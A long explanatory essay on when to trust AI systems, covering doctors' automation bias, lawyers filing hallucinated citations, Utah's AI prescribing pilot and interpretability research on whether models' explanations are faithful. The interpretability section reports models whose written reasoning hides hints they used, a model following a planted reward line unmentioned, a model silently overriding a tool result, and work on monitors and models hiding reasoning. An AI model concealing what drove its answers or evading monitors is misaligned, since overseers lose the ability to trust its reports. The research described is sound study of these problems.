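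A later trial tested a way to help doctors tell which recommendations to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. One group saw only the recommendations. The other group also learned how accurate the model was on benchmarks, and saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case, based on the average verdict of three models from different families. The second group scored significantly higher.

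I expect a red light to be more useful to a doctor than general training that some answers will be wrong, because the light marks the particular answer to check again. The trial gave both cues together, so it can't separate their effects.

 

The ratings may also work less well outside a trial. Researchers planted these errors in one model's advice, so three other models had a good chance of noticing them. Kelly and colleagues found in *Humanity's First Exam* that models share some of their natural mistakes, and a wrong answer will get a green light when all the models make the same mistake.

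### What doctors lose by ignoring a better system

The evidence on undertrust comes from comparing doctors and AI systems working separately. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which coordinates language models. The test recreates 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the work, explains that the doctor or AI system must decide which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and releases information only on request.

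EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* reports that the system, MAI-DxO, found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the complex cases. Physicians found it in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a second set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

A physician with references who consulted the system but kept her own diagnosis whenever the two differed would still be right 36% of the time. If she always deferred to the system, she would be right 83% of the time. She could do better still by overruling it only when it was wrong and she was right, but the system was wrong in only 17 cases out of 100, so there were at most 17 such cases. It was right where she was wrong in at least 47. When exactly one of them was right, it was the system at least 79% of the time (73% for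 emergency cases). Her disagreement alone is therefore a poor reason to reject its answer, and she needs specific evidence about the case.

These figures overstate what hospitals now lose by not using the system. The physicians worked alone, whereas a doctor with a baffling case would normally call a specialist. The *New England Journal* cases are also far from typical of a doctor's work, and neither set of figures covers what happened to patients. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to the system while doctors assess them independently.

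Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a separate study, also in *Science*, by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel. An OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on the records of actual emergency patients. For one patient, the model correctly suggested that a history of lupus, an autoimmune condition that can inflame the heart, explained the symptoms. A doctor who dismisses such a suggestion because it came from a machine could do as much harm as one who accepts a planted error, but nobody is likely to record the dismissal as an AI failure.

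### Lawyers who did not look up their cases

In lawyers' best-known failure with language models, a lawyer asks a model for precedents, the model produces some that don't exist, and the lawyer cites them in court. Preventing this required no legal insight. One such case, involving ChatGPT, made headlines in 2023. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the programmer Willison (2025) recalls expecting the story to spread widely enough to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake.

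The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions about material invented by AI. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the vendor Vaquill (2026). *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated content, so an opponent's accusation isn't enough. The party may be someone without a lawyer. The total is a poor measure of how often lawyers make this mistake, because nobody knows how many filings drew on a model. Use of AI has grown so much since 2023 that the rate per filing may have fallen.

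Judges are losing patience with AI errors in legal briefs. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a ruling in which the judge wrote that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse", fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. The judge still granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite invented citations, "because they were right on the merits". In a January ruling, Judge Linda Kevins of New York State's Supreme Court noted that such citations waste opponents' and courts' time and money, and put real judges' names on opinions they never wrote.

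Recchia's volunteers spent 20 minutes on a legal question and often still couldn't tell whether GPT-4 was right. These lawyers had the training and databases to find out in about a minute whether a case existed, but they didn't check. Confirming that a real case supports the point takes longer, because someone has to read it, and establishing that no later case contradicts it takes longer still. Courts can spot an invented case more easily than a real one that doesn't support the point or that a later case contradicts, so a database of court findings probably captures the most visible part of the problem.

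One plausible reason a trained professional would skip a one-minute check is that a case name with a volume, a page number and a quotation normally meant that somebody had found the case and read at least some of it. A language model can produce the same details for a case that doesn't exist, and a lawyer who has judged citations by their form for twenty years may not notice that the form no longer shows that anybody read the case.

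A tool's good record can also lead people to stop checking its answers too soon. Suppose a tool invents one citation in a hundred. A lawyer who checks the first fifty has a 61% chance of finding nothing wrong, and might reasonably stop checking. But if she then files briefs with 30 citations each, without spending the half hour per brief it would take to look them all up, about one brief in four will contain at least one invented case.

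Lawyers who use specialised software still need to check its answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. It gives *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals court decision, as an example. It also mentions a new court rule requiring verification that the authorities cited in filings "exist and are accurately cited". Such a rule suits this problem well because every lawyer can do the check, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the model.

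### Utah's acne pilot

Utah lets an AI system build up a prescribing record under supervision that loosens in stages, because regulators have no quick way to look up whether it prescribes safely. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI issues first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne.

In the pilot described in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay a $4.99 subscription, enter their health information and family history, and upload photographs of their face in different lighting. The system maps the skin and recommends a treatment, and the prescription goes to the patient or a local pharmacy. Patients check in weekly, and those who aren't improving move to a human clinician. The AI can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*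 (Sunil, 2026) adds that the app scores the acne's severity and that patients with severe or complicated acne go to a doctor.

For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. The AI then issues prescriptions by itself and physicians review every one afterwards, up to the 500th. (The company's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that this stage covers the next 500 or so, which would make the total about 600.) From then on, physicians check only a weekly sample.

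The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for this one service for twelve months. The state calls this "regulatory mitigation" and says it is not an endorsement. Nolla may not use the relief for anything outside its proposal. It sends the state monthly reports, which Zach Boyd, the director of the AI policy office, said cover "the number of patients that they've served, any outcomes they've observed". The agreement also provides for outside auditors to receive data with the patients' identities removed.

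In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic had been using AI since January 2026 to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and hypertension. In April the state's medical licensing board sent the AI office a letter urging it to suspend that pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the 14 board members signed the letter, according to the state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Boyd said the office included board members in planning the later acne pilot.

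Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said that in the Doctronic pilot the state had in effect given a medical licence to "something that is not human". Sunil reports that Bressman and other experts don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but want standards as rigorous as those for doctors. Such standards are hard to specify. A doctor's licence rests on exams and a limited period of supervised practice, but if Mancoridis and colleagues are right about keystones, a model may need a longer record than a person does.

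### What 500 good prescriptions can show

Suppose physicians review 500 prescriptions and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, and errors occur independently, the chance of finding none in *n* prescriptions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table gives that chance for several error rates, and the number of serious errors to expect if the service later treats 100,000 people.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance that 100 cases show none | Chance that 500 cases show none | Expected errors in 100,000 patients |
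|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | practically zero | 5,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 500 | 82% | 37% | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% | 10 |

The first 100 cases are good for exposing a common fault, such as an app that fails on photographs patients take themselves, but they would probably miss an error that affects one patient in 500. After 500 cases with no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 0.6%, or 1 in 167. Both stages would more likely than not miss an error that harms one patient in a thousand.

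All this assumes that the reviewing physicians notice every error. If they catch only half, the upper limit doubles to about 1.2%. The diagnostic trials give some reason to worry that physicians will miss errors, since a physician who reviews the AI's recommendation sees its answer before forming her own. She also works from what the app collected, so if a patient left something out or the photographs didn't show it, the prescription will look right to her. Weekly check-ins should reveal some of these cases later, but if a patient gives up and cancels the subscription, the error may never be recorded.

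The 500 cases must also resemble the later ones. If a condition that looks like acne in photographs affects 2% of the people who sign up, only about ten of the 500 patients will have it. Even if the system gave a quarter of such patients the wrong treatment, there would be a 6% chance that it treated all ten correctly. A smaller group of patients might not appear in the record at all. The record also covers only one version of the system, so if Nolla retrains its model after the 500th patient, the earlier cases are weaker evidence about the new version.

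Fadul says the company tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If physicians had judged that the system handled all of them correctly, the upper limit on its error rate would be about 3 in 10,000, one-twentieth of the lowest limit that 500 live cases can provide. The live stages would then mainly test whether real patients resemble the test cases, and they can detect large differences quite well.

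According to *Prescription Refills by AI?*, Doctronic reported that its AI matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That leaves four disagreements, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of anywhere from about 0.2% to 2%. The figure measures agreement with physicians, who may themselves have been wrong, and it comes from urgent care, while the pilot was for renewing prescriptions. Physicians also had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medication before the AI could act alone. Counting by class is sensible, because a good record with blood pressure tablets is little evidence that the AI will handle insulin well. But even if the AI made no errors in those 250 renewals, its true error rate for that class could still be as high as 1.2%.

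Weekly sampling adds to the record slowly. If physicians checked, say, 20 prescriptions a week, they would review about 1,000 a year. They would find an error that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 prescriptions about once a year, however many patients the service was treating. Sampling is better for noticing that a system has become much worse than for finding rare errors. Physicians could find more rare errors by deliberately choosing cases to check, such as those of patients who have unusual histories or stop responding to check-ins.

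An error rate of 1 in 167 may be acceptable for acne creams, where most mistakes mean a few weeks of irritation or no improvement, but it would be alarming for blood thinners. Much of the pilot's safety therefore comes from its narrow limits. Fadul hopes to extend the service to patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza, but each of these changes would need new evidence beyond the pilot's record. A fair assessment would also compare the service with the care patients would otherwise get, which Boyd says often means long waits and high prices. Nobody has put a doctor's acne prescriptions through the same 500-case review.

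The agreement bars Nolla's terms of service from disclaiming or limiting the company's legal liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. This safeguard works even if the error rate stays unknown, and it gives Nolla, which knows the most about how its system fails, a financial reason to look for errors that 500 reviews would miss.

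## Comparing a model's account of its reasoning with what happens inside it

A teacher who doubts that a student understands an answer asks how the student got it. A good explanation is strong evidence of understanding, because it is hard to invent the right steps without knowing the method, and the teacher can also infer from it what else the student can probably do. Leyton-Brown and Shoham hoped to use explanations similarly to reduce the amount of testing that models need, on the assumption that a system actually used the procedure it described.

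Researchers call a model's explanation faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. An explanation can be clear and mathematically correct without being faithful, and nobody can tell whether it is faithful just by reading it. Researchers have to compare it with the process itself, which they can now do for some answers.

### Two routes to 95

In the best-known comparison, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. They found that the model uses two routes at once. One adds approximate sizes, so something near 36 plus something near 60 gives something near 92. The other uses only the last digits, because the model has memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number ending in 5 that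 is closest to 92. The estimate doesn't need to be accurate, since anything between 90 and 100 leads to the same answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. Most schoolchildren would say the same, and each step is correct. But when the researchers traced the answer in this longer conversation, they found the same two routes as before, neither of which involves carrying a 1.

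Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training strengthened whatever internal method produced correct sums, while the explanations came from imitating text in which people described how people add.

The model's explanation was partly right, since both the schoolbook method and the last-digit route use the fact that 6 and 9 make 15. But its account of how it found the tens digit was false. This doesn't change the answer, but it affects what an examiner should infer from it. Someone who can carry can add numbers of any length by repeating the same step, while a rough estimate and a table of last digits may not work for longer numbers. An examiner who believed the explanation could wrongly conclude that the model can add those too.

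The explanation also left out that the component that handles "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is active in places where nobody has written a sum. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped predict that a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It also helped predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped this component for the one that handles two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which ends in 8 as 9 plus 9 does. A student who used addition this flexibly without being told to would seem to understand it quite well.

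### How researchers trace a route

Engineers know exactly which calculations a computer performs when it runs a language model, and they know what they trained the model to do, but they don't know the procedure that connects the two. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe this gap using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. In these terms, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the problem correctly but its own procedure incorrectly.

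Researchers looking for the procedure start with the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes each word. Individual units, called neurons, are hard to interpret because many seem to have several unrelated functions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement for part of the model, built from 30 million components called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a sum near 92. The researchers named the features by reading passages that activated them. They then made a diagram of steps for each prompt by calculating how strongly the active features influenced one another, discarding the weak connections and grouping similar features by hand.

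Because the diagram describes the replacement, the researchers checked it against the original model. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the diagram showed a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used Texas as an intermediate step, although it also had a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin.

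The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even those cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and nobody can interpret the difference. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model drew on at each point, without explaining why it drew on them. So the evidence that the two addition routes exist is stronger than the evidence that the model never carries, since a carrying step could be in the part that nobody can interpret.

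Researchers can also find structure that isn't there. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose numbers are random. These networks have learned nothing, so a method that explains one convincingly can't be trusted on a trained network without further tests.

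Tracing can also support a model's explanation. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances, and explained that the case pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active before the word had appeared in the conversation. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. So preeclampsia was a reason for its original answer. A doctor who read this explanation and the one about carrying the 1 could not tell that only the one about preeclampsia was faithful.

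### Hints that the written reasoning leaves out

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its sum after giving the answer. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text seems likely to be more faithful because the answer is supposed to follow from it. Anthropic tested this in its 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions in two versions, one plain and one with a hint towards a particular option. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the option. Others were improper, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. If a model chose the hinted option only when it saw the hint, the hint had probably changed its answer. The researchers then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned using the hint, and corrected the results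 for switches that would have happened by chance.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. For the improper hints, the figures were 20% and 29%. The models' unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than their faithful reasoning, so they weren't leaving the hints out to save space. The extra length could also mislead readers, since people in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment trusted longer explanations more. Training a model to get more answers right made its reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

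The experiment counted only cases where a hint had changed the answer, so these figures don't mean that most of what reasoning models write is false. Using a hint is also so easy that a model doesn't need to write anything down, but harder tasks may be different. A 2025 Google DeepMind paper, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, found that models had trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was too difficult to complete without written steps, which an observer can read.

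However, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A small experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a hint can still change a model's answer without the model mentioning it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked the model for a random odd number. When its background instructions included a line of code that rewarded even numbers, it almost always answered with an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. Without that line, it always gave an odd number. The researchers warn that this behaviour is sensitive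 to the exact prompt, so the result is only an example and can't be compared with the 25% rate.

### People misreport their reasons too

People also give unfaithful explanations, so it would be unfair to conclude from a model's unfaithful explanations that it doesn't understand. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence about people in "Telling more than we can know". In one of their studies, passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have mattered, almost everyone said no.

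Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their own judgements and offer a plausible theory instead. An outsider who knows only the situation tends to offer the same theory. This is very close to what Lindsey and colleagues think happened with the sum, where the model gave the explanation anyone would expect.

The comparison shows that a system can do something well but explain its method badly. It does not make the model's explanations more reliable, and there is reason to rely on them less than on a person's. People learn to explain themselves by living among others whose minds work much like their own, so even their guesses are often roughly right. A model's explanations draw on the same human ideas, but its methods can be quite unlike ours. So its explanations are most likely to mislead when its method is least human, which is also when a judge most needs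 a correct explanation.

The second reason is that we know more about when to trust people's reports than models'. Someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper can accurately report carrying the 1, because it was a conscious step, but few people would expect them to know why a face looks familiar. Nobody has made a comparable distinction for models, though models do have some access to their own states. In experiments Lindsey published in 2025, researchers inserted a concept into a model's activations and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model named the concept about a fifth of the time.

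### A board nobody showed the model

If a model's explanations are poor evidence of understanding, its internal states may be better evidence. Supporters of model-based accounts look for understanding in those states, and they often cite a model that learned the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues described the model in 2022 in *Emergent World Representations*.

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move flips the opponent's discs that it traps. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from millions of randomly generated games. The lists didn't include the board or the rules, but the model learned to continue them with moves that were almost always legal. It couldn't have done this just by memorising games, because another copy, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, produced legal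 moves in those games nearly as often.

To test whether the model was keeping track of the board, the researchers trained a separate program, called a probe, to work out from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with roughly a quarter of the time when it used activations from an untrained network. This comparison guards against the dead salmon problem, in which a method finds patterns even where there is nothing to find.

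A probe can still find information that the model never uses, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an unsolved problem. Li and colleagues tested whether their model used the board information by changing its activations so that the probe would classify one disc as the opposite colour. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that position. It therefore seems to have represented the board and used that representation to choose moves.

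The model doesn't necessarily track the board as a person would. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the board was much easier to read if the probe looked for "my disc" and "the opponent's disc" rather than black and white discs. A 2024 analysis, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found that the model worked out the state of the squares from many small local rules, which together gave an accurate result, as the mix of methods did for the sum.

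### Streets that don't exist

A second experiment gives reason for caution about the first. In 2024 Keyon Vafa, who also worked on the potemkin study, and a different group of researchers published *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The next turn the models predicted was almost always possible, and a probe could identify the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time. By the standards applied to the Othello model, these models appeared to have learned the city's street layout.

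The researchers then tried to draw the map implied by the models' routes. It contained streets that don't exist, including some that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. They also checked pairs of journeys that had reached the same intersection by different routes and had the same destination. Both journeys in a pair should have the same onward routes available. A model trained on the shortest routes treated such pairs as equivalent only about one time in ten. When the researchers forced it to take a detour at 1% of its turns, the share of journeys it completed correctly fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

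The researchers discovered this by examining the routes the models produced, without needing to trace any internal steps. Probing the models' internals had given encouraging results, but a behavioural test with altered journeys showed that what the probe detected wasn't enough. This favours an ability-based account of understanding, or at least its methods. A good internal map would be useful mainly because it lets a driver cope with a closed road, and closing a road tests directly for such a map.

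The type of training data also mattered. Vafa and his co-authors applied their tests to Othello, where a model trained on random games did well and one trained on championship games did much worse. The taxi model that did best was also trained on random routes rather than sensible ones. Good players and drivers use only a small part of the possible moves and routes, so a model can learn to predict their choices without learning the rest of the game or the map.

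### Three levels of understanding

The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz use evidence of this kind to argue that models do understand some things. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, published in 2025, they treat understanding as seeing connections and distinguish three levels:

- **Conceptual understanding.** The model connects the different ways in which one thing can appear. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, Lindsey and colleagues found many features that respond to the same idea in English, French and Chinese.
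- **Understanding of the state of the world.** The model connects facts and keeps track of changes, as the Othello model does with the board.
- **Principled understanding.** The model stops relying on separate memorised facts and finds a procedure that ties them together. Small models trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2, first memorised the sums they saw. With much more training, they developed a method based on rotation that also worked for sums they had never seen.

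These levels are more useful than a single verdict because they let a judge say what a model has understood and how well. The 36 + 59 example falls between the second and third levels, since the model has memorised the last-digit table but applies it very widely.

Beckmann and Queloz also accept that a model's understanding differs greatly from ours, because it can run several mechanisms for the same task in parallel. The model that reached Austin through Texas also had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, and a later question might activate only the shortcut. Even clear evidence of principled understanding therefore shows only that the model has the right procedure available. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer also needs to know how often the model uses that procedure.

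Anyone persuaded by Searle can accept all these findings and still deny that they show understanding. The Othello board inside the model is a pattern of numbers, and Searle would say that the man in the room could manipulate those numbers without understanding them. But the findings count against the claim that language models have only surface statistics about which words follow which.

### From complete explanations to translation

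For years, Anthropic's interpretability team hoped to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted its priorities to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found complete explanations difficult, but translating a model's internal activity into text was proving feasible. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

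Some researchers think the original goal is closer than this suggests. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, argue that individual neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. The neurons they chose detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually not as well as classifiers trained for the purpose. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further, arguing that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of internal numbers. If that is right, researchers could study the model itself instead of an imperfect replacement. But even if they knew what each neuron responds to, they would still have to work out how a vast number of neurons combine to produce one answer.

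The translation tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026 uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first receives activations and describes them in ordinary language. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction, on the theory that the second can succeed only if the description contains the important information. After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

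The translations have already helped explain strange behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The translations suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's real first language was Russian, well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found questions translated into English with answers still in the original language.

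In another test, the user asked Opus 4.6 to do a calculation with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the translations, it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own result. A user who saw only the reply would have thought that the tool had produced the answer.

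### Who checks the translation?

Like the explanations they were supposed to replace, translations of activations are fluent text from a language model, and some of it is invented. For a passage about Korean historical records, one translation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false statements like this were common and did not become rarer with training. General themes were more reliable than details, and a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the translations of several neighbouring words.

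They could measure this only for statements about the passage, which anyone can check against the text. The most important statements are about what the model suspects or intends, and there is no original text to compare those with. Since the tool produces false statements about the passage, it probably produces false statements about the model's thoughts too.

The second copy of the model provides a partial check, since a false description should make the activations harder to reconstruct. On average, deleting a true statement harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual statements. The overall score is also less impressive than it looks, because a description can score fairly well by summarizing the passage without revealing anything about the model's reasoning. Before the main training, the researchers taught both copies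 to work with summaries of the text the model had been reading, and this alone usually recovered 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations.

Because the two copies train together, they might also develop a private code that a human reader would misunderstand. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

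The best checks use evidence from outside the tool. In the Russian case, this was the faulty training data. For the rigged calculation, the researchers confirmed the explanation by tracing the model's features. They also edited translations to see whether the model's behaviour would change. Where a translation said that the code rewarded even numbers, they replaced "reward" with "penalty", converted the edited text back into activations and inserted the difference into the model. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. A similar edit meant to replace a planned "rabbit" with "mouse" in a rhyming poem worked only about half the time.

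Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to use a more indirect method to study whether a model suspects that it is being tested. They couldn't observe the suspicion, so they checked whether it appeared in the translations when one would expect it. It appeared far more often in safety tests than in ordinary use. Among 50 of Anthropic's own coding sessions, the method flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing tests. Another model did the flagging, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of a sample of 186 translations. That agreement is about whether a translation mentions being tested, so it doesn't establish whether the model under study suspected a test.

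All this supports Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' recommendation to use translations as leads for an investigation. An investigator with a few days can check a translation by looking for the training data or running an experiment, but an automatic monitor that must decide within seconds whether to stop a model has to act on an unchecked one. It is still uncertain how often such monitors raise false alarms or miss real problems. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published the day before Lindsey's announcement, describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

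## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Researchers who want to know what a model was thinking have to rely on uncertain evidence. Establishing that a mathematical answer is correct can be much easier, because a computer can check a proof even if nobody understands the proof or the system that produced it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Within about a day, volunteers had confirmed by computer that it was correct, although nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

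Bernhard Riemann formulated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for *s* greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to all complex numbers except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann's hypothesis is that all these other points have real part ½, so they lie on a single line. Their positions determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a standard estimate. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the estimate is about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, this error stays about as small as it could be, however far one counts. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) states that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

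### Seventeen million lines and no paper

In August, Anthropic reported that Claude could not resolve the hypothesis, though it improved a related result while trying. Alpöge writes in a four-page note that the later work ran from 6 October to 16 November. According to Maier, the argument adapts Stepanov's method, which proved a similar statement about certain curves with polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repetition, and Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for imitating it. He admits that he hasn't mastered large parts of the argument.

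He released the proof only as code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof step by step. The archive has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026). It contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments to guide a reader.

News reports often give the length as 250,000 pages. That figure comes from Alpöge's note, which mentions a prose version, drafted with Claude, that ran past 250,000 pages and that he chose not to publish. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, keeps the prose and the code apart. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, has a picture caption that gives the length as "17 million lines of code, or 250,000 pages", as if the pages were a printout of the code. The mistake is easy to miss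 because it works out at about 70 lines a page, which is plausible for printed code. Later versions and a rival manuscript added more figures:

| Document | Length |
|---|---|
| Alpöge's note | 4 pages |
| Lean code released on 20 November | 17.4 million lines |
| Unpublished prose draft | over 250,000 pages |
| Compact Lean version of 25 November | 112,827 lines |
| Partial guide for human readers | 265 pages |
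| Unrelated proof attempt by Alessandro Masullo | 940 pages |

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its mathematical library, endorsed the certification. Outsiders had good reason to want a check that did not depend on Anthropic's word, since the company had made its stock-market debut the day before the announcement. (Alpöge's note calls the cynical reading of this timing false.)

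### How Lean checks a proof

The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* includes a theorem that is short enough to follow in full. With the names changed, it reads:

`theorem swap_parts (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A := fun ⟨x, y⟩ => ⟨y, x⟩`

Everything before `:=` is the statement, which is that if *A* and *B* are both true, then *B* and *A* are both true. The rest is the proof. In Lean, a proof of "*A* and *B*" is a pair consisting of a proof of *A* and a proof of *B*. This proof is a procedure that takes such a pair, names its parts `x` and `y`, and returns them in the opposite order. Lean checks it by comparing what each position in the result requires with what the author put there. The first position requires a proof of *B*, which `y` is, and the second requires a proof of *A*, which `x` is. If the author had forgotten to swap `x` and `y`, Lean would find `x` where a proof of *B*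 is required and reject the proof.

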